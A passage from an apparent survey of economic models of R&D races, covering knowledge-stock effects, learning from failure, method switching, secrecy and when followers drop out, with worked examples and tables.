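Konrad and Kovenock find that a competitor's spending across the steps can add up to several times what the final prize is worth to it, although no competitor expects a loss when the race begins. Money already spent can't be recovered, so a competitor that is level again after several expensive steps has the same reason to fight as it had at the start.

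### Whether a longer race helps the follower

A longer race gives the follower more chances to recover and the leader more chances to extend its lead. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) find that total effort in a tug-of-war stays below a fixed fraction of the prize's value, however large a lead is needed to win. As the gap grows, the leader's chance of winning the next battle approaches certainty even when the finish is still far away.

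They trace this to the fact that, in both the tug-of-war and the multi-stage race, the order of past wins and losses doesn't matter. An early win therefore counts for as long as the race lasts, and advantages can build up. They contrast this with a contest that goes to the first player to win a set number of battles in a row, where a single loss wipes out the leader's run. As the required run gets longer, total effort in that contest can come arbitrarily close to the full value of the prize. A tug-of-war that sometimes resets to level at random also stays competitive.

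In R&D, a new technology that made earlier work obsolete would have much the same effect as a reset. Whether a follower is willing to continue therefore depends more on how easily a lead can disappear than on how many steps remain.

### Followers who gamble

A follower may also be able to switch research methods. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) models a race in which each competitor chooses at every moment between a safe method, which advances it at a steady rate, and a risky one, which may move it forward or set it back. Each can also quit for good. Only the current leader can make the discovery, and its discovery hazard is constant while it stays in the race.

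The follower always chooses the risky method, however poor its average return, and quits once it is too far behind. If both competitors used the safe method, the gap would never change, and the follower would be paying for nothing. The risky method gives it a chance to take the lead, and it can limit its losses by quitting if the gamble goes badly. As the uncertainty in the risky method shrinks to zero, so does the gap at which the follower quits, and it again drops out as soon as it falls behind.

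The leader avoids a risky method if its average return is no higher than the safe method's, and always uses it if its average return is much higher. If the average return is only moderately higher, the leader uses the risky method when the follower is close to quitting, because a lucky advance would end the competition.

Liu also finds that a higher discovery hazard for the leader makes the lead more valuable, so catching up is worth more, but leaves the follower less time to do so. When the hazard is low, raising it makes the follower tolerate a larger gap before quitting, but beyond a certain point, raising it further makes the follower quit sooner.

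## Races in which past research counts

In the multi-stage races above, past research counts only when it completes a step. Doraszelski removes the steps and lets every unit of past research raise the chance of a discovery. In many cases this reverses the multi-stage result, and the follower works harder than the leader.

### The knowledge stock

Two identical firms compete for one prize. Each has a knowledge stock, which is its accumulated past research, and its discovery hazard is

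h = λu + γz^ψ

where u is the firm's current effort and z is its stock. The number λ measures how much current work raises the chance of a discovery now, and γ does the same for past work. If ψ is 1, each unit of knowledge adds equally to the hazard. If ψ is above 1, each unit adds more than the last. Setting γ to zero gives back the memoryless race.

A firm's knowledge stock z grows with its research effort u and decays at rate δ, so it changes by u − δz a year. With a decay rate of 0.2, a firm that stops all research loses about 18% of its stock in the first year. Doraszelski uses the decay to represent firms losing knowledge as staff leave.

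The formula also fits research that relies on slow experiments, such as growing cultures of bacteria. Here u is the number of cultures a firm starts and z is the number still growing. Cultures finish at random times, and a fixed share of those that finish contain the discovery. Starting another culture today does not change the chance of discovery today, so λ is zero, and "decay" means that experiments end. At a decay rate of 0.2 per year, each experiment takes five years on average.

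### Two reasons to work

If the cost of effort is u²/2, a firm's best effort is

u = λ(P − V) + V_z

where P is the prize and V the value of being in the race, as before, and V_z is the amount by which one more unit of knowledge would raise V. The first term is the motive to win now. The second is the motive to add to the stock, which helps if the race goes on. In the memoryless race V_z is zero, which with λ equal to 1 leaves the earlier rule that effort equals P − V.

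A very large stock of knowledge weakens both motives, because the firm is then almost sure to win soon. V is therefore close to P, and neither a discovery today nor another unit of knowledge would add much. Doraszelski calls this the "pure knowledge effect", and it would also apply to a firm with no rival.

Holding the firms' stocks of past research fixed isolates the first motive. The model is the memoryless race solved earlier, with a prize of 1, except that a firm's stock adds a constant amount to its discovery hazard at no further cost. A lone firm's effort then falls from 0.36 to 0.15 if its stock adds 0.5 a year to its hazard, and to 0.09 if it adds 1. The next table gives the results for two firms.

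| Hazard from past research (first firm, second firm) | First firm's effort | Second firm's effort | Combined spending per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.25, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.42 |

In the last row, being in the race is worth 0.47 to the leader and 0.25 to the follower. A discovery would be worth 1 to either of them, so the follower would gain more from it and works harder. The leader still has a 58% chance of winning.

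### When the follower outworks the leader

Doraszelski solves the full model, in which stocks change and both motives operate, for five versions of the hazard. The discount rate is 10.5% a year, knowledge decays at a rate of 0.2, effort u costs u²/2, and the loser gets a fifth of the winner's prize. Doraszelski took these values largely from studies of the pharmaceutical industry, then set the prize in each version so that a race between two firms with no initial knowledge would last three years on average.

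| Discovery hazard | Prize | Who spends more | When combined spending is highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (memoryless) | 0.248 | Neither | Always the same |
| z | 0.137 | Follower | Unequal stocks |
| u + z | 0.0435 | Follower | Unequal stocks |
| u + √z (adjusted near zero) | 0.0350 | Follower | Unequal stocks |
| u + z² | 0.1035 | Leader at first, follower later | Equal stocks |

The last column compares positions with the same combined stock. Spending in multi-stage races peaks when the firms are level, but here a small lead has much less effect on who wins. The fixed-stock example suggests why unequal firms may spend more in total than level ones. The first units of knowledge reduce effort the most, so if two firms start level, moving knowledge from one to the other raises the effort of the firm that loses it by more than it lowers the effort of the firm that gains it.

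The exception, u + z², has increasing returns to knowledge. Raising the stock from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the discovery hazard, while raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 adds 0.09. A firm with some knowledge therefore has a stronger reason to acquire more, and at low stocks this outweighs the pure knowledge effect. Once the two firms' stocks total about 0.64, the follower always spends more than the leader. If the race lasts long enough, each stock settles at 0.54, so 0.64 is a little over halfway to the long-run total of 1.08.

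In one simulation of this version, the leader starts with half of that long-run stock and the follower with none. The follower spends less at first, but its spending rises sharply and overtakes the leader's, which falls throughout. Decay also helps close the gap in knowledge, since a firm with more knowledge loses more.

A follower can catch up in knowledge and still be likely to lose the race. With the hazard u + z, Doraszelski starts one firm at one and a half times its long-run stock of knowledge and the other at zero. The follower works harder at every moment. It would win 14% of the time if the race ended almost immediately, and its chance rises to 28% over a long race. The leader eases off because it loses little of its advantage by doing so.

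### How a firm responds to its rival's knowledge

Whether a firm speeds up or slows down as its rival learns more depends mainly on its own stock of knowledge. If the hazard is u + z and the rival's stock is 0.5, a firm with a stock of at least 0.31 is sure to work harder as the rival learns more. So a follower can respond this way too. Doraszelski argues that this happens because a stronger rival will probably end the race sooner, so the firm can spend heavily without expecting to keep it up for long.

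Firms with little knowledge instead slow down when a rival gets stronger. Some of their effort builds knowledge for later use, and a stronger rival is more likely to end the race before they can use it. When the hazard depends on the stock of knowledge alone, a follower always slows down as its rival's stock grows, and only a leader with a large stock speeds up. Loury's race with up-front costs has a similar pattern because the firm pays first and gets its chance of success afterwards.

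How firms respond to a rival's learning also depends on the size of the prize. With the hazard u + z, firms slow down as the rival learns if the prize is a tenth as large, whatever the knowledge stocks, and speed up if it is ten times as large. In the simulated races, though, a firm's own growing knowledge affects its spending more than its rival's does.

### How far the results have been tested

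Doraszelski's equations have no exact solution when past research counts, so he finds the equilibria numerically, approximating V by a polynomial in the two stocks. For the five versions in the table, the remaining error in the equation for V is around a ten-millionth of the prize or less. He looks only for equilibria in which identical firms use identical strategies. His calculations suggest that there is only one such equilibrium for each set of values, but he doesn't prove it.

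To test whether the patterns depend on the chosen parameter values, Doraszelski solves the model for 1,458 combinations of them, half with constant returns to knowledge (ψ = 1) and half with increasing returns (ψ = 2). The prize, λ and γ each vary by a factor of 100, and the decay rate ranges from zero to ten times its original value. The median length is below one year for half of the races and above 30 years for a tenth.

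With constant returns, the follower outspends the leader in every case that Doraszelski keeps, a firm always spends less as its own knowledge stock grows, and combined spending is highest when the firms' stocks are unequal. With increasing returns, the follower spends more from every position in only 13% of cases. The knowledge gap still closes from every position in 68% of cases, and in 74% combined spending is highest when the stocks are equal.

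These regularities come from a large sample of cases and have not been proved. Doraszelski drops 3% of the cases because their numerical errors are too large and under 1% because they contradict some of the results, and attributes the contradictions to numerical problems. The accuracy required was also much looser than in the five main versions. Only the version with √z has diminishing returns, perhaps the most natural assumption for many fields.

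### Why multi-stage races give the opposite answer

In both kinds of model, a firm's effort depends on how much it would gain from a success. In the two-step race, the next success wins the prize for the leader but only brings the follower level. Grossman and Shapiro call the tendency to work harder after completing a step the "pure progress effect". In their simulations, which covered a wide range of prizes, costs and discount rates, a firm never raised its effort after falling behind.

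In Doraszelski's race, a discovery wins the same prize for either firm, and an hour of work adds the same amount to either firm's immediate chance of discovery. The leader's knowledge gives it a separate chance of success that it keeps even if it stops working. Doraszelski repeats a referee's comparison of such a firm to someone who earns a PhD and then makes great discoveries from the couch. In a multi-stage race, by contrast, a leader that stops working never finishes.

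Doraszelski expected that the leader would have more reason to work if past research helped only in combination with current effort. Wang (2016), in *R&D, patents and innovation*, tested this by replacing the hazard u + z with u × z and keeping the other values the same. The pure knowledge effect disappeared, and the leader now outspent the follower. The follower made little attempt to catch up, because a firm with no stock of knowledge has no immediate chance of a discovery, whatever it spends.

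Wang's test changed the difficulty of discovery as well as the form of the hazard. Doraszelski had adjusted the prize to keep the length of the race constant, but Wang left it as it was, and discovery became so hard that both firms let their knowledge decay. The chance that either would ever succeed was under 4%. The fixed-stock example, where somebody always succeeds in the end, still gives the same answer. If the leader's knowledge makes each unit of its effort 50% more productive, instead of adding 0.5 to its hazard, the leader works at 0.86 and the follower at 0.78.

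The two forms also differ in whether the race has a finish line. If knowledge doesn't decay, the hazard u × z describes a firm moving towards a line it cannot see, with a chance of success per unit of progress that rises as it advances. The hazard u + z doesn't fit this description, because a firm could succeed without advancing. The contest in which Doraszelski's follower catches up is therefore, strictly speaking, not a race over an unknown distance.

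A knowledge stock also does not guarantee that followers catch up. In the single-stage race of Fudenberg and colleagues, experience also raises the discovery hazard, yet the follower drops out at once. Each firm must either pay the full cost of research or quit, and the race cannot support two firms paying that cost. Firms in Doraszelski's model can always do a little research at almost no cost, so they have no reason to quit.

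### Telling the two apart in a real project

If the leading team stopped work for six months, any drug trials under way or crops in the ground would keep producing results for some time, and Doraszelski's formula describes this kind of past research fairly well. It is a poor fit for software, methods and half-finished designs, which would produce nothing until somebody went back to work. The Human Genome Project, which Doraszelski cites as a case of catching up, also fits the formula badly, because sequencing stops when the machines are off.

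The race also depends on whether the leader gets more out of the same work. Two laboratories may each test a thousand compounds next month, but if one can use its earlier data to choose better compounds, its knowledge multiplies the effect of its effort. If the follower must reproduce the leader's intermediate results before it can win, the project has stages. A follower can sometimes avoid reproducing those results by taking another route. Wang gives the example of Qualcomm, which in 1989 chose not to build on the mobile-phone technology in which Nokia and Motorola were strong, and instead worked on CDMA, a different radio technology.

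The leader and follower may also stand to gain different amounts from the same discovery. In *Dynamic investment strategies and leadership in product innovation*, Dawid, Keoula and colleagues (2023) keep Doraszelski's form of hazard but let the market determine the prize. Both firms already sell an older product, which would lose some sales to the new one. The firm with more knowledge outspends its rival only if it has a much smaller share of the existing market. In the paper's motivating example, Apple and Samsung each had about 3% of the laptop market when they introduced tablets in 2010, while Hewlett-Packard and Dell, with 18% and 12%, entered the tablet market in earnest only in 2013.

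Dawid and colleagues also find that a firm spends less as its rival's stock of knowledge grows, even if its own stock is large. A knowledgeable rival would soon bring out its own version, so being first is worth less.

Both models assume that each firm knows exactly how much the other knows. Dawid and colleagues concede that a firm can't observe its rival's knowledge directly and has to rely on industry experts, employees hired from the rival, or espionage. A follower that underestimates the gap might put in more or less effort than these results imply, depending on how much it knows itself.

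## Learning from failure when the discovery rate is unknown

In most of the race models so far, firms know that the discovery is possible and how their effort affects the chance of making it. Real firms may not know whether a discovery is feasible or how quickly research would produce it, so failure makes them more pessimistic.

### How failure changes belief

Suppose two firms are trying to make a drug that works in a new way. Both think there is a 60% chance that such a drug is feasible. If it is, each firm has a discovery hazard of 0.5 a year, and their discovery times are independent. If it isn't, neither will ever succeed.

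Out of 1,000 projects like this one, 600 would be feasible. With both firms at work, the combined hazard on a feasible project is 1 a year, so after one year about 37% of the feasible projects, or 221, are still unsolved, along with all 400 infeasible ones. Only 221 of the 621 unsolved projects are feasible, so a year without a discovery lowers the firms' belief in feasibility from 60% to 36%.

Write p₀ for the initial belief, λ for the discovery hazard per unit of work if the discovery is feasible, and A for the total work that all firms have done without success. The belief is then

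p = p₀e^(−λA) / (p₀e^(−λA) + 1 − p₀)

*Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) uses this rule to study how an organiser should design a prize contest. The rule is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that the drug is feasible start at 1.5 to 1, and each year of fruitless work by one firm multiplies them by 0.61. Only the total work matters, so a rival's fruitless year lowers a firm's belief as much as its own does.

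| Years without success | Belief with one firm | Belief with two firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 48% | 36% |
| 2 | 36% | 17% |
| 3 | 25% | 7% |

Failure is strong evidence here because the firms would probably have discovered a feasible drug quickly. If each firm's hazard were 0.05 a year instead of 0.5, three years of failure by both firms would lower the belief only to 53%.

This set-up combines features of common and independent targets. A finish line exists either for both firms or for neither, and if it exists, each firm has its own distance to it.

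### When to quit

Suppose the prize is 10, research costs each firm 1 a year at the full rate, and there is no discounting. A firm can also work more slowly, which reduces its cost proportionally. If its belief in feasibility is p, working at the full rate earns it 10 × 0.5 × p a year on average, which covers the cost as long as p is at least 20%. In general, a firm quits when its belief falls to running cost / (λ × prize).

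Below 20%, the firm has no reason to continue in the hope of learning something useful, because another month's failure would only make the next month look worse, and a success would end the race.

When belief falls from 60% to 20%, the odds fall from 1.5 to 0.25, which takes about 3.6 years of work combined across firms. One firm alone quits after 3.6 years, two firms after 1.8, and four after 0.9.

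With more rivals, firms quit sooner, but they quit at the same belief about whether the project is feasible. That belief stays the same because a firm stops paying as soon as a rival succeeds, and the chance that two firms succeed at the same instant is negligible. As Halac and colleagues show, the overall chance of discovery therefore doesn't depend on the number of firms. In this example, the firms solve 500 of 1,000 projects, or 50%, and abandon another 100 that were feasible.

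Expected total spending is also the same, about 2.4, whether one or two firms work. Firms in Lee and Wilde's model overspend partly because faster work costs disproportionately more. Here, two firms working for one year cost the same as one firm working for two years, so rivalry brings the discovery forward at no extra cost.

Firms may instead be sure that the discovery is feasible but not know how fast it will come. If the unfavourable case is a hazard of 0.05 a year instead of zero, the two firms continue for 2.8 years, because failure is weaker evidence and a slow project still has some value. If the slow hazard were 0.1 or more, they would never quit, since even the slow project would cover its costs.

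### When firms can vary their effort

A firm with rising costs can respond to bad news by slowing down before it quits. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, find that effort in such a race declines as time passes without success and that firms may leave. For a given belief, more rivals tend to raise each firm's effort, as in Lee and Wilde's race. But more rivals also change how quickly beliefs evolve, so effort isn't higher at every date in a race with more firms.

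In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain derives an exact formula for a similar model. Each firm's effort equals the probability it assigns to the discovery being feasible, multiplied by the effort it would make if feasibility were certain. In the memoryless race with a prize of 1, a cost of half the square of effort and no discounting, n firms that are sure the discovery is feasible each work at 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1). This is 0.67 for two firms and 0.89 for five. If they initially believe the discovery is 60% likely to be feasible, they work as follows.

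| Years without success | Two firms: belief | Two firms: effort of each | Five firms: belief | Five firms: effort of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.40 | 60% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 43% | 0.29 | 22% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 32% | 0.21 | 12% | 0.11 |
| 3 | 24% | 0.16 | 8% | 0.07 |

Each of the five firms works harder at first, but after about four and a half months each is working less hard than either firm in the two-firm race. A study of industry spending could therefore find that competition raises or lowers research effort, depending on how long the firms had been trying.

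Past work does not help a firm succeed in Hussain's model, but it still affects effort. Firms that have done a lot of work ease off because they suspect that nobody will win. A firm with a large knowledge stock also eases off in Doraszelski's race, but because it will probably win soon.

Firms in Hussain's model never quit because, like those in Doraszelski's, they can always do a little research at almost no cost. Hussain attributes the exits in Malueg and Tsutsui's model to a fixed cost that firms pay continuously while they stay in the race. The fixed-cost model is probably a better fit for a laboratory that has to pay rent and salaries.

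Effort can also rise for a while in Hussain's model, because it shares Reinganum's assumption that the prize grows at the discount rate. With two firms and a discount rate of 10%, effort falls from the start if the initial belief is 60%, but rises at first if it is 95%. Effort eventually levels off at 0.05 for each of two firms, or 0.02 for each of five. The odds of feasibility then fall by 10% a year while the prize grows by 10% a year, so the changes cancel out.

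Hussain compares this pattern to research on cold fusion, the idea that nuclear fusion could produce energy at room temperature. Work surged after two University of Utah scientists announced a positive result in 1989, fell when most attempts to repeat it failed, and then continued at a low level. The comparison is weak for the last phase. In the model, all firms hold the same belief, and effort levels off only because the prize keeps growing. But according to Hussain, the scientists who carried on were those who still thought there was something in the original experiment.

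Doubt about whether a discovery is feasible also keeps firms out of the race. With a prize of 1 and an entry fee of 0.05, Hussain's formula implies that ten firms would enter if they were sure the discovery was feasible, but only six if they thought it was 60% likely to be.

### When a rival makes partial progress

In the two-step race solved earlier, both firms know that the discovery is feasible, and a firm slows from 0.35 to 0.25 when its rival completes the first step. Choi (1991), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty*, points out that when firms don't know whether the discovery is feasible, a rival's intermediate success puts a firm behind but also suggests that the project is less difficult than the firm had thought. A follower may therefore work harder after falling behind.

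The two-step race shows roughly how much doubt a firm must have for a rival's success to make it speed up. Suppose that either both steps are feasible or neither is, so completing the first proves that the second is feasible too. Before either firm has completed the first step, doing so would gain a firm at most 0.53, and only if the project is feasible, so its effort is at most 0.53 times the probability it assigns to feasibility. After a rival completes the step, the follower's effort is 0.25. The follower therefore speeds up if it had put that probability below 47%. If it was almost certain of feasibility, it slows down, as before.

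*Experimentation in Dynamic R&D Competition* (Dosis and Muthoo, 2019) shows how the value of the product determines which effect dominates. Two firms must each complete a research stage and then a development stage, and the first to complete both wins the prize. They see each other's results, and a firm that has stopped can start again.

Suppose each period of work costs 1 and gives a 10% chance of completing the current stage if the project is feasible. Once one firm completes the research stage, both know the project is feasible. The follower must then decide whether it can still profit from the race. In each period, it has a 9% chance of catching up by completing the research stage while the leader fails to finish.

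If the product is worth 30, being level in the development stage is worth 9.7 to each firm. A 9% chance of drawing level is then worth 0.88, less than the cost of 1, so the follower quits. If the product is worth 40, being level is worth 14.7 and a 9% chance of it is worth 1.33, so the follower stays. The follower switches from quitting to staying at a product value of about 32.7.

A leader's position is worth 22.7 just below the dividing line, where its rival will quit, and 17.2 just above it, where the rival will stay. In the research stage, before either firm has made progress, both will therefore persist through more failure for the slightly less valuable product. They stop when their belief falls to 45% for a product worth 32, and to 57% for one worth 33.

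Firms that shared their profits would pursue the product worth 33 until their belief that it was feasible fell to 43%. Competing firms stop too soon because whoever succeeds first pays for the research that proves the product feasible, and the other firm then uses that knowledge to compete.

Dosis and Muthoo give the example of superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance. In 1986 Bednorz and Müller reported superconductivity in a ceramic at 35 kelvin, a higher temperature than had seemed possible. Physicists concluded that other such materials might exist, and hundreds joined the search after another team presented one that worked at about 90 kelvin. The example is better evidence for the effect of good news about feasibility than for the whole model, because a researcher who found a better material could win recognition without first repeating the earlier discovery.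 Most of those who joined therefore had little catching up to do.

### Switching to a safer method

A firm that grows pessimistic about one method may try another before it leaves the race. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, model two firms that choose at every moment between an established method with a known discovery rate and a new one that may be faster or may never work. The established method always has some chance of success, so one of the firms eventually makes the discovery.

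If the firms are equally good at using the new method, each switches to the established method when the new one's expected hazard falls to the same level. Suppose the established method has a hazard of 0.2 a year and the new one has a hazard of 0.5 a year if it works. The firms switch when their belief that the new method works falls to 40%. If they start at 60% and both use the new method, this takes about ten months. They don't go back, because they learn nothing about the new method from failures with the established one. Rivalry causes no distortion in this case, and the firms switch at the belief that minimizes the expected wait for a discovery.

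The result changes if one firm is better at using the new method. Suppose the stronger firm's hazard with that method is 0.5, the weaker firm's is 0.4, and the discount rate is 10%. The stronger firm still switches at 40%. The weaker firm's choice depends on how much of the prize goes to the winner, which Das and Klein treat as the strength of patent protection.

| Winner's share of the prize | Belief at which the weaker firm switches |
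|---|---|
| 50% | 65% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 100% | 46% |

At a belief of 50%, the two methods give the weaker firm the same immediate chance of success. But its failures with the new method make the stronger firm more pessimistic, so the stronger firm abandons the method sooner. The weaker firm loses from this if the firms split the prize equally, so it switches early, but it gains from discouraging its rival if the winner takes everything, so it then switches late. The discovery comes soonest, on average, when the winner gets 60% of the prize.

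Das and Klein suggest that strong patents could therefore help explain a fall in the productivity of drug research. The effect is small in this example. Giving the winner the whole prize instead of 60% of it keeps the weaker firm on the new method only about two months longer.

### If firms cannot see each other's failures

These models mostly assume that a firm knows when its rivals have failed. In a single-step race, this is more reasonable than it sounds. If success is public and ends the race, then as long as the race continues, everyone knows that nobody has succeeded.

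But a firm also has to know how much work its rival has done. In the drug example, suppose one firm secretly stops at the start and the other assumes its rival is still working. The active firm quits after 1.8 years, thinking the chance of feasibility has fallen to 20%. Given the work actually done, the chance is still 38%.

A success may also stay hidden. Halac and colleagues consider contests in which only the organiser and the successful firm know about a success until the contest ends. Applying their conditions to the drug example gives these results for two firms.

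| When a rival learns of a success | Who gets the prize | When firms quit | Chance of at least one discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | First to succeed | 1.8 years | 50% |
| At the end | First to succeed | 1.5 years | 46% |
| At the end | Shared equally among all who succeed | 2.4 years | 55% |

When the first firm to succeed takes the whole prize, secrecy discourages firms because a rival may already have won. When firms share the prize, that possibility encourages them, because a rival's hidden success would mean that the discovery is feasible and that half the prize is still available. But a firm may then spend money on a discovery that its rival has already made.

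Secrecy has a stronger effect when there is no single prize. In *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) study two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results, and who each keep whatever their own experiments earn. The players always experiment at least as much as they would if results were public. A player who sees the other continue can't tell whether the other has succeeded, so it stays more hopeful than if it could see the other's failures. This result does not carry over directly to a winner-takes-all race, where a rival's success would also take the prize away.

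Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren (2023), in *The Effects of Rivalry on Scientific Progress under Public vs Private Learning*, examine a race between two scientists who don't know whether a breakthrough is possible. Each experiment may produce nothing, a minor result or a breakthrough. Either scientist can stop and publish their best result, which leaves the other with nothing. When a breakthrough is doubtful or rare and experiments often produce nothing, the scientists tend to keep going longer if results are public. A scientist with one minor result can then see that the other has found nothing and continue, instead of publishing immediately for fear that the other will publish first. When a breakthrough is probably possible and experiments usually produce something, private results can lead to more experimentation, because scientists are less afraid of a rival whose results they can't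 see.

Akcigit and Liu (2013) argue in *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* that firms keep their dead ends secret because they benefit when competitors waste time on them. Firms may also begin with different private estimates of a project's promise, as in the race that Moscarini and Squintani (2003) analyse in *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information*.

Results can take time to arrive even if nobody hides them. In *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026), investors arrive one after another, each decides once how much of its budget to spend, and every result appears after a fixed delay. Without the delay, they all spend their full budgets until their shared belief reaches a threshold, and then investment stops for good.

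With a long enough delay, investment stops and restarts. Suppose the prize is 1, an investor spending its full budget pays 0.2, and its discovery hazard if the technology works is 0.7 per delay period. Starting from a 40% belief, investors spend fully for about half of the first delay period and then nothing for the rest. They have not yet seen any failures, so their belief is still 40%, but they fear that somebody before them has already made the winning investment and is waiting for the result. When the first results are due and no success appears, that fear recedes, and investment resumes at 40% of the budget. The investors who resume are soon more pessimistic about the technology than those who held back. If investors start out 90% confident, investment declines without pausing.

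## An unknown amount of progress, and when competitors drop out

In the drug example, each year of failure made further work look less worthwhile, and the firms eventually quit. Doubt about how far away a discovery is can affect firms differently from doubt about whether it is feasible. Whether a firm continues depends on whether its chance of success per unit of progress rises or falls as it goes on. If that chance falls, a firm may quit even when it is certain that a finish line exists, but if it rises, a firm that doubts the line exists may still have good reason to search everywhere the line could be.

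### One firm, three beliefs

Suppose the prize is 160, each unit of progress costs 1, and there is no discounting. A unit of progress then pays for itself if it has at least a 0.625% chance of success. The table compares three beliefs about the finish line.

| Belief | Chance on the first unit | Chance per unit after 60 units | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between 0 and 100 | 1% | 2.5% | Continues until it succeeds |
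| Even odds that there is no line, otherwise uniform between 0 and 100 | 0.5% | 0.71% | Covers all 100 units, then quits |
| Long-tailed, with even odds that the line is beyond 50 | 2% | 0.91% | Quits after 110 units |

Under the second belief, the first unit costs 1 and returns only 0.8 on average. The firm should start anyway, because each failure raises the chance of success on each remaining unit. At the start, the project is worth 5. After 50 units without success, the probability that a finish line exists has fallen from 50% to 33%, but the value of continuing has risen to 11.7.

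The long-tailed firm is always certain that the finish line exists. After z units of work, its chance of success per further unit is 1/(50 + z), so the longer it has worked, the further it probably has to go. After 110 units, it has an even chance of needing more than 160 further units. It quits at that point if it hasn't succeeded, which happens to 31% of such firms.

In *Duplicative search*, Matros and Smirnov (2016) draw a similar contrast. Firms that begin to invest never stop early if their belief is uniform, but they may suspend the project if their belief is exponential with some probability that the project cannot succeed.

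A firm may have reason to continue even when its chance of success falls below the break-even level, because that chance may recover. This happens in Grossman and Shapiro's example of a firm that expects the prize at either 10 or 30 units.

### A duel with a uniform target

The race now has two competitors moving at the same speed, and the finish line is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 units. The leader has covered 60 units and the follower 50, and neither has succeeded. The odds below are derived from the definitions of common and independent targets, not taken from a published result.

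With independent targets, the leader's remaining distance is anywhere from 0 to 40 and the follower's anywhere from 0 to 50. The follower has an 80% chance of also having 40 units or less to go. In that case the two are equally placed, and the follower wins half the time. Otherwise it loses. The follower therefore wins 40% of the time.

With a common target, the follower never wins. The leader has already covered the follower's next ten units without finding the finish line, so the line must be between 60 and 100. By the time the follower reaches 60, the leader is at 70, and the leader reaches every new unit first. In the memoryless race, the follower wins 50% of the time.

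The result changes if the follower can move faster.

| Follower's speed compared with the leader's | Independent targets | Common target | Memoryless race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 40% | 0% | 50% |
| 1.25 times | 50% | 0% | 56% |
| 1.5 times | 58% | 50% | 60% |
| Twice | 69% | 75% | 67% |

If the target is common, the follower can win only by overtaking the leader before the leader reaches the line. A follower moving at 1.25 times the leader's speed draws level at 100, which is too late. A follower moving at twice the leader's speed draws level at 70 and wins if the line is further on. A fast follower does better with a common target than with independent ones, because the leader can no longer win once the follower has passed it.

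When the distance to the finish line is unknown, a follower can win only if the distance differs between competitors or the follower can move faster. In the memoryless race, the follower has an even chance only because the firms' targets are independent. If two firms share one exponentially distributed target and move at the same speed, the follower never wins.

Firms may not know whether they have a common target or independent ones. Suppose that before the duel they thought the two equally likely. A common target had a 40% chance of being beyond 60, in which case both firms would fail. With independent targets, the chance that both would fail was 20%. The fact that both failed therefore raises the probability of a common target from one half to two thirds, and the follower's chance of winning at equal speed is 13%.

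Vickers studied the cases between the two extremes, where rival firms' uncertainties are partly correlated. As the correlation increases, fewer firms stay active. The remaining firms work harder under some conditions but not others. One likely reason firms drop out is that an extra firm has little chance of succeeding where the others have failed.

### How large a lead makes the follower quit

In the duel with a common target and equal speeds, the follower should quit no matter how small the gap or how large the prize. With independent targets, whether it should quit depends on the cost of continuing.

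Suppose each firm pays 1 per unit of progress until somebody wins. If the leader is at 60 and the follower at 50, the race lasts 14.7 units on average. The follower wins 40% of the time, so it needs a prize of at least 36.7 to cover its expected costs. The leader wins 60% of the time and needs only 24.4. If the prize is 30, the leader expects to profit whether or not the follower stays, while the follower expects to lose 2.7 and should quit. Without a rival, the follower would expect to gain 5.

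More generally, write L for the largest distance the leader may still have to go and F for the largest distance the follower may. The follower should stay if

prize ≥ F − L/3

With the leader at 60, L is 40. The follower then stays in the race if it is at most 3.3 units behind for a prize of 30, 13.3 units for a prize of 40, or 33.3 units for a prize of 60. A follower that stays in at the start has no reason to quit later, because its prospects improve as both firms advance without success.

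This duel is a case of the single-stage race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, where the follower drops out at once if the prize is too small to support two firms. Here, a prize below 26.7 is too small for two firms level at 60. With a larger prize, a follower that is close enough can profitably stay in the race even though it cannot take the lead.

### Luck in learning

*Dropout Behavior in R&D Races with Learning* (Lippman and McCardle, 1987) makes progress uncertain, whereas in the models so far the same amount of work always produced the same amount of progress. In its two-firm race, spending on research builds experience, which raises a firm's chance of making the discovery, but how quickly a firm learns depends partly on luck. A follower can therefore overtake a leader that has spent just as much.

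If the firms are identical, the race has only one equilibrium. In it, the leader never drops out, and the follower drops out if the leader gains a significant lead. This outcome falls between that of the memoryless race, where both firms keep competing, and that of a race where the slightest lead is decisive and one firm immediately has a monopoly.

How large a lead must be depends on the prize, the cost of research and the speed of learning. A simple example, made up here rather than taken from their paper, shows how. Firms can be beginners, intermediates or experts. A beginner cannot make the discovery, an intermediate has a discovery hazard of 0.1 a year, and an expert has one of 0.5. An active firm pays 1 a year and takes two years on average to move up a level, with the same chance of moving up at every moment. The prize is 10, and there is no discounting.

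We can again work backwards. Two experts are equally likely to win, and their race lasts one year on average, so staying is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to each. For an intermediate facing an expert, three things can happen next. It can make the discovery (at a rate of 0.1 a year), it can become an expert itself (0.5), or its rival can win (0.5). Staying is therefore worth

(0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.82

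A beginner facing an expert can either move up to that position or lose, so staying is worth

(0.5 × 1.82 − 1) / (0.5 + 0.5) = −0.09

The same method gives the remaining values.

| Firm's own level | Against a beginner | Against an intermediate | Against an expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 1.74 | 0.47 | −0.09 (quits) |
| Intermediate | 5.01 | 3.03 | 1.82 |
| Expert | 8.00 (rival quits) | 5.45 | 4.00 |

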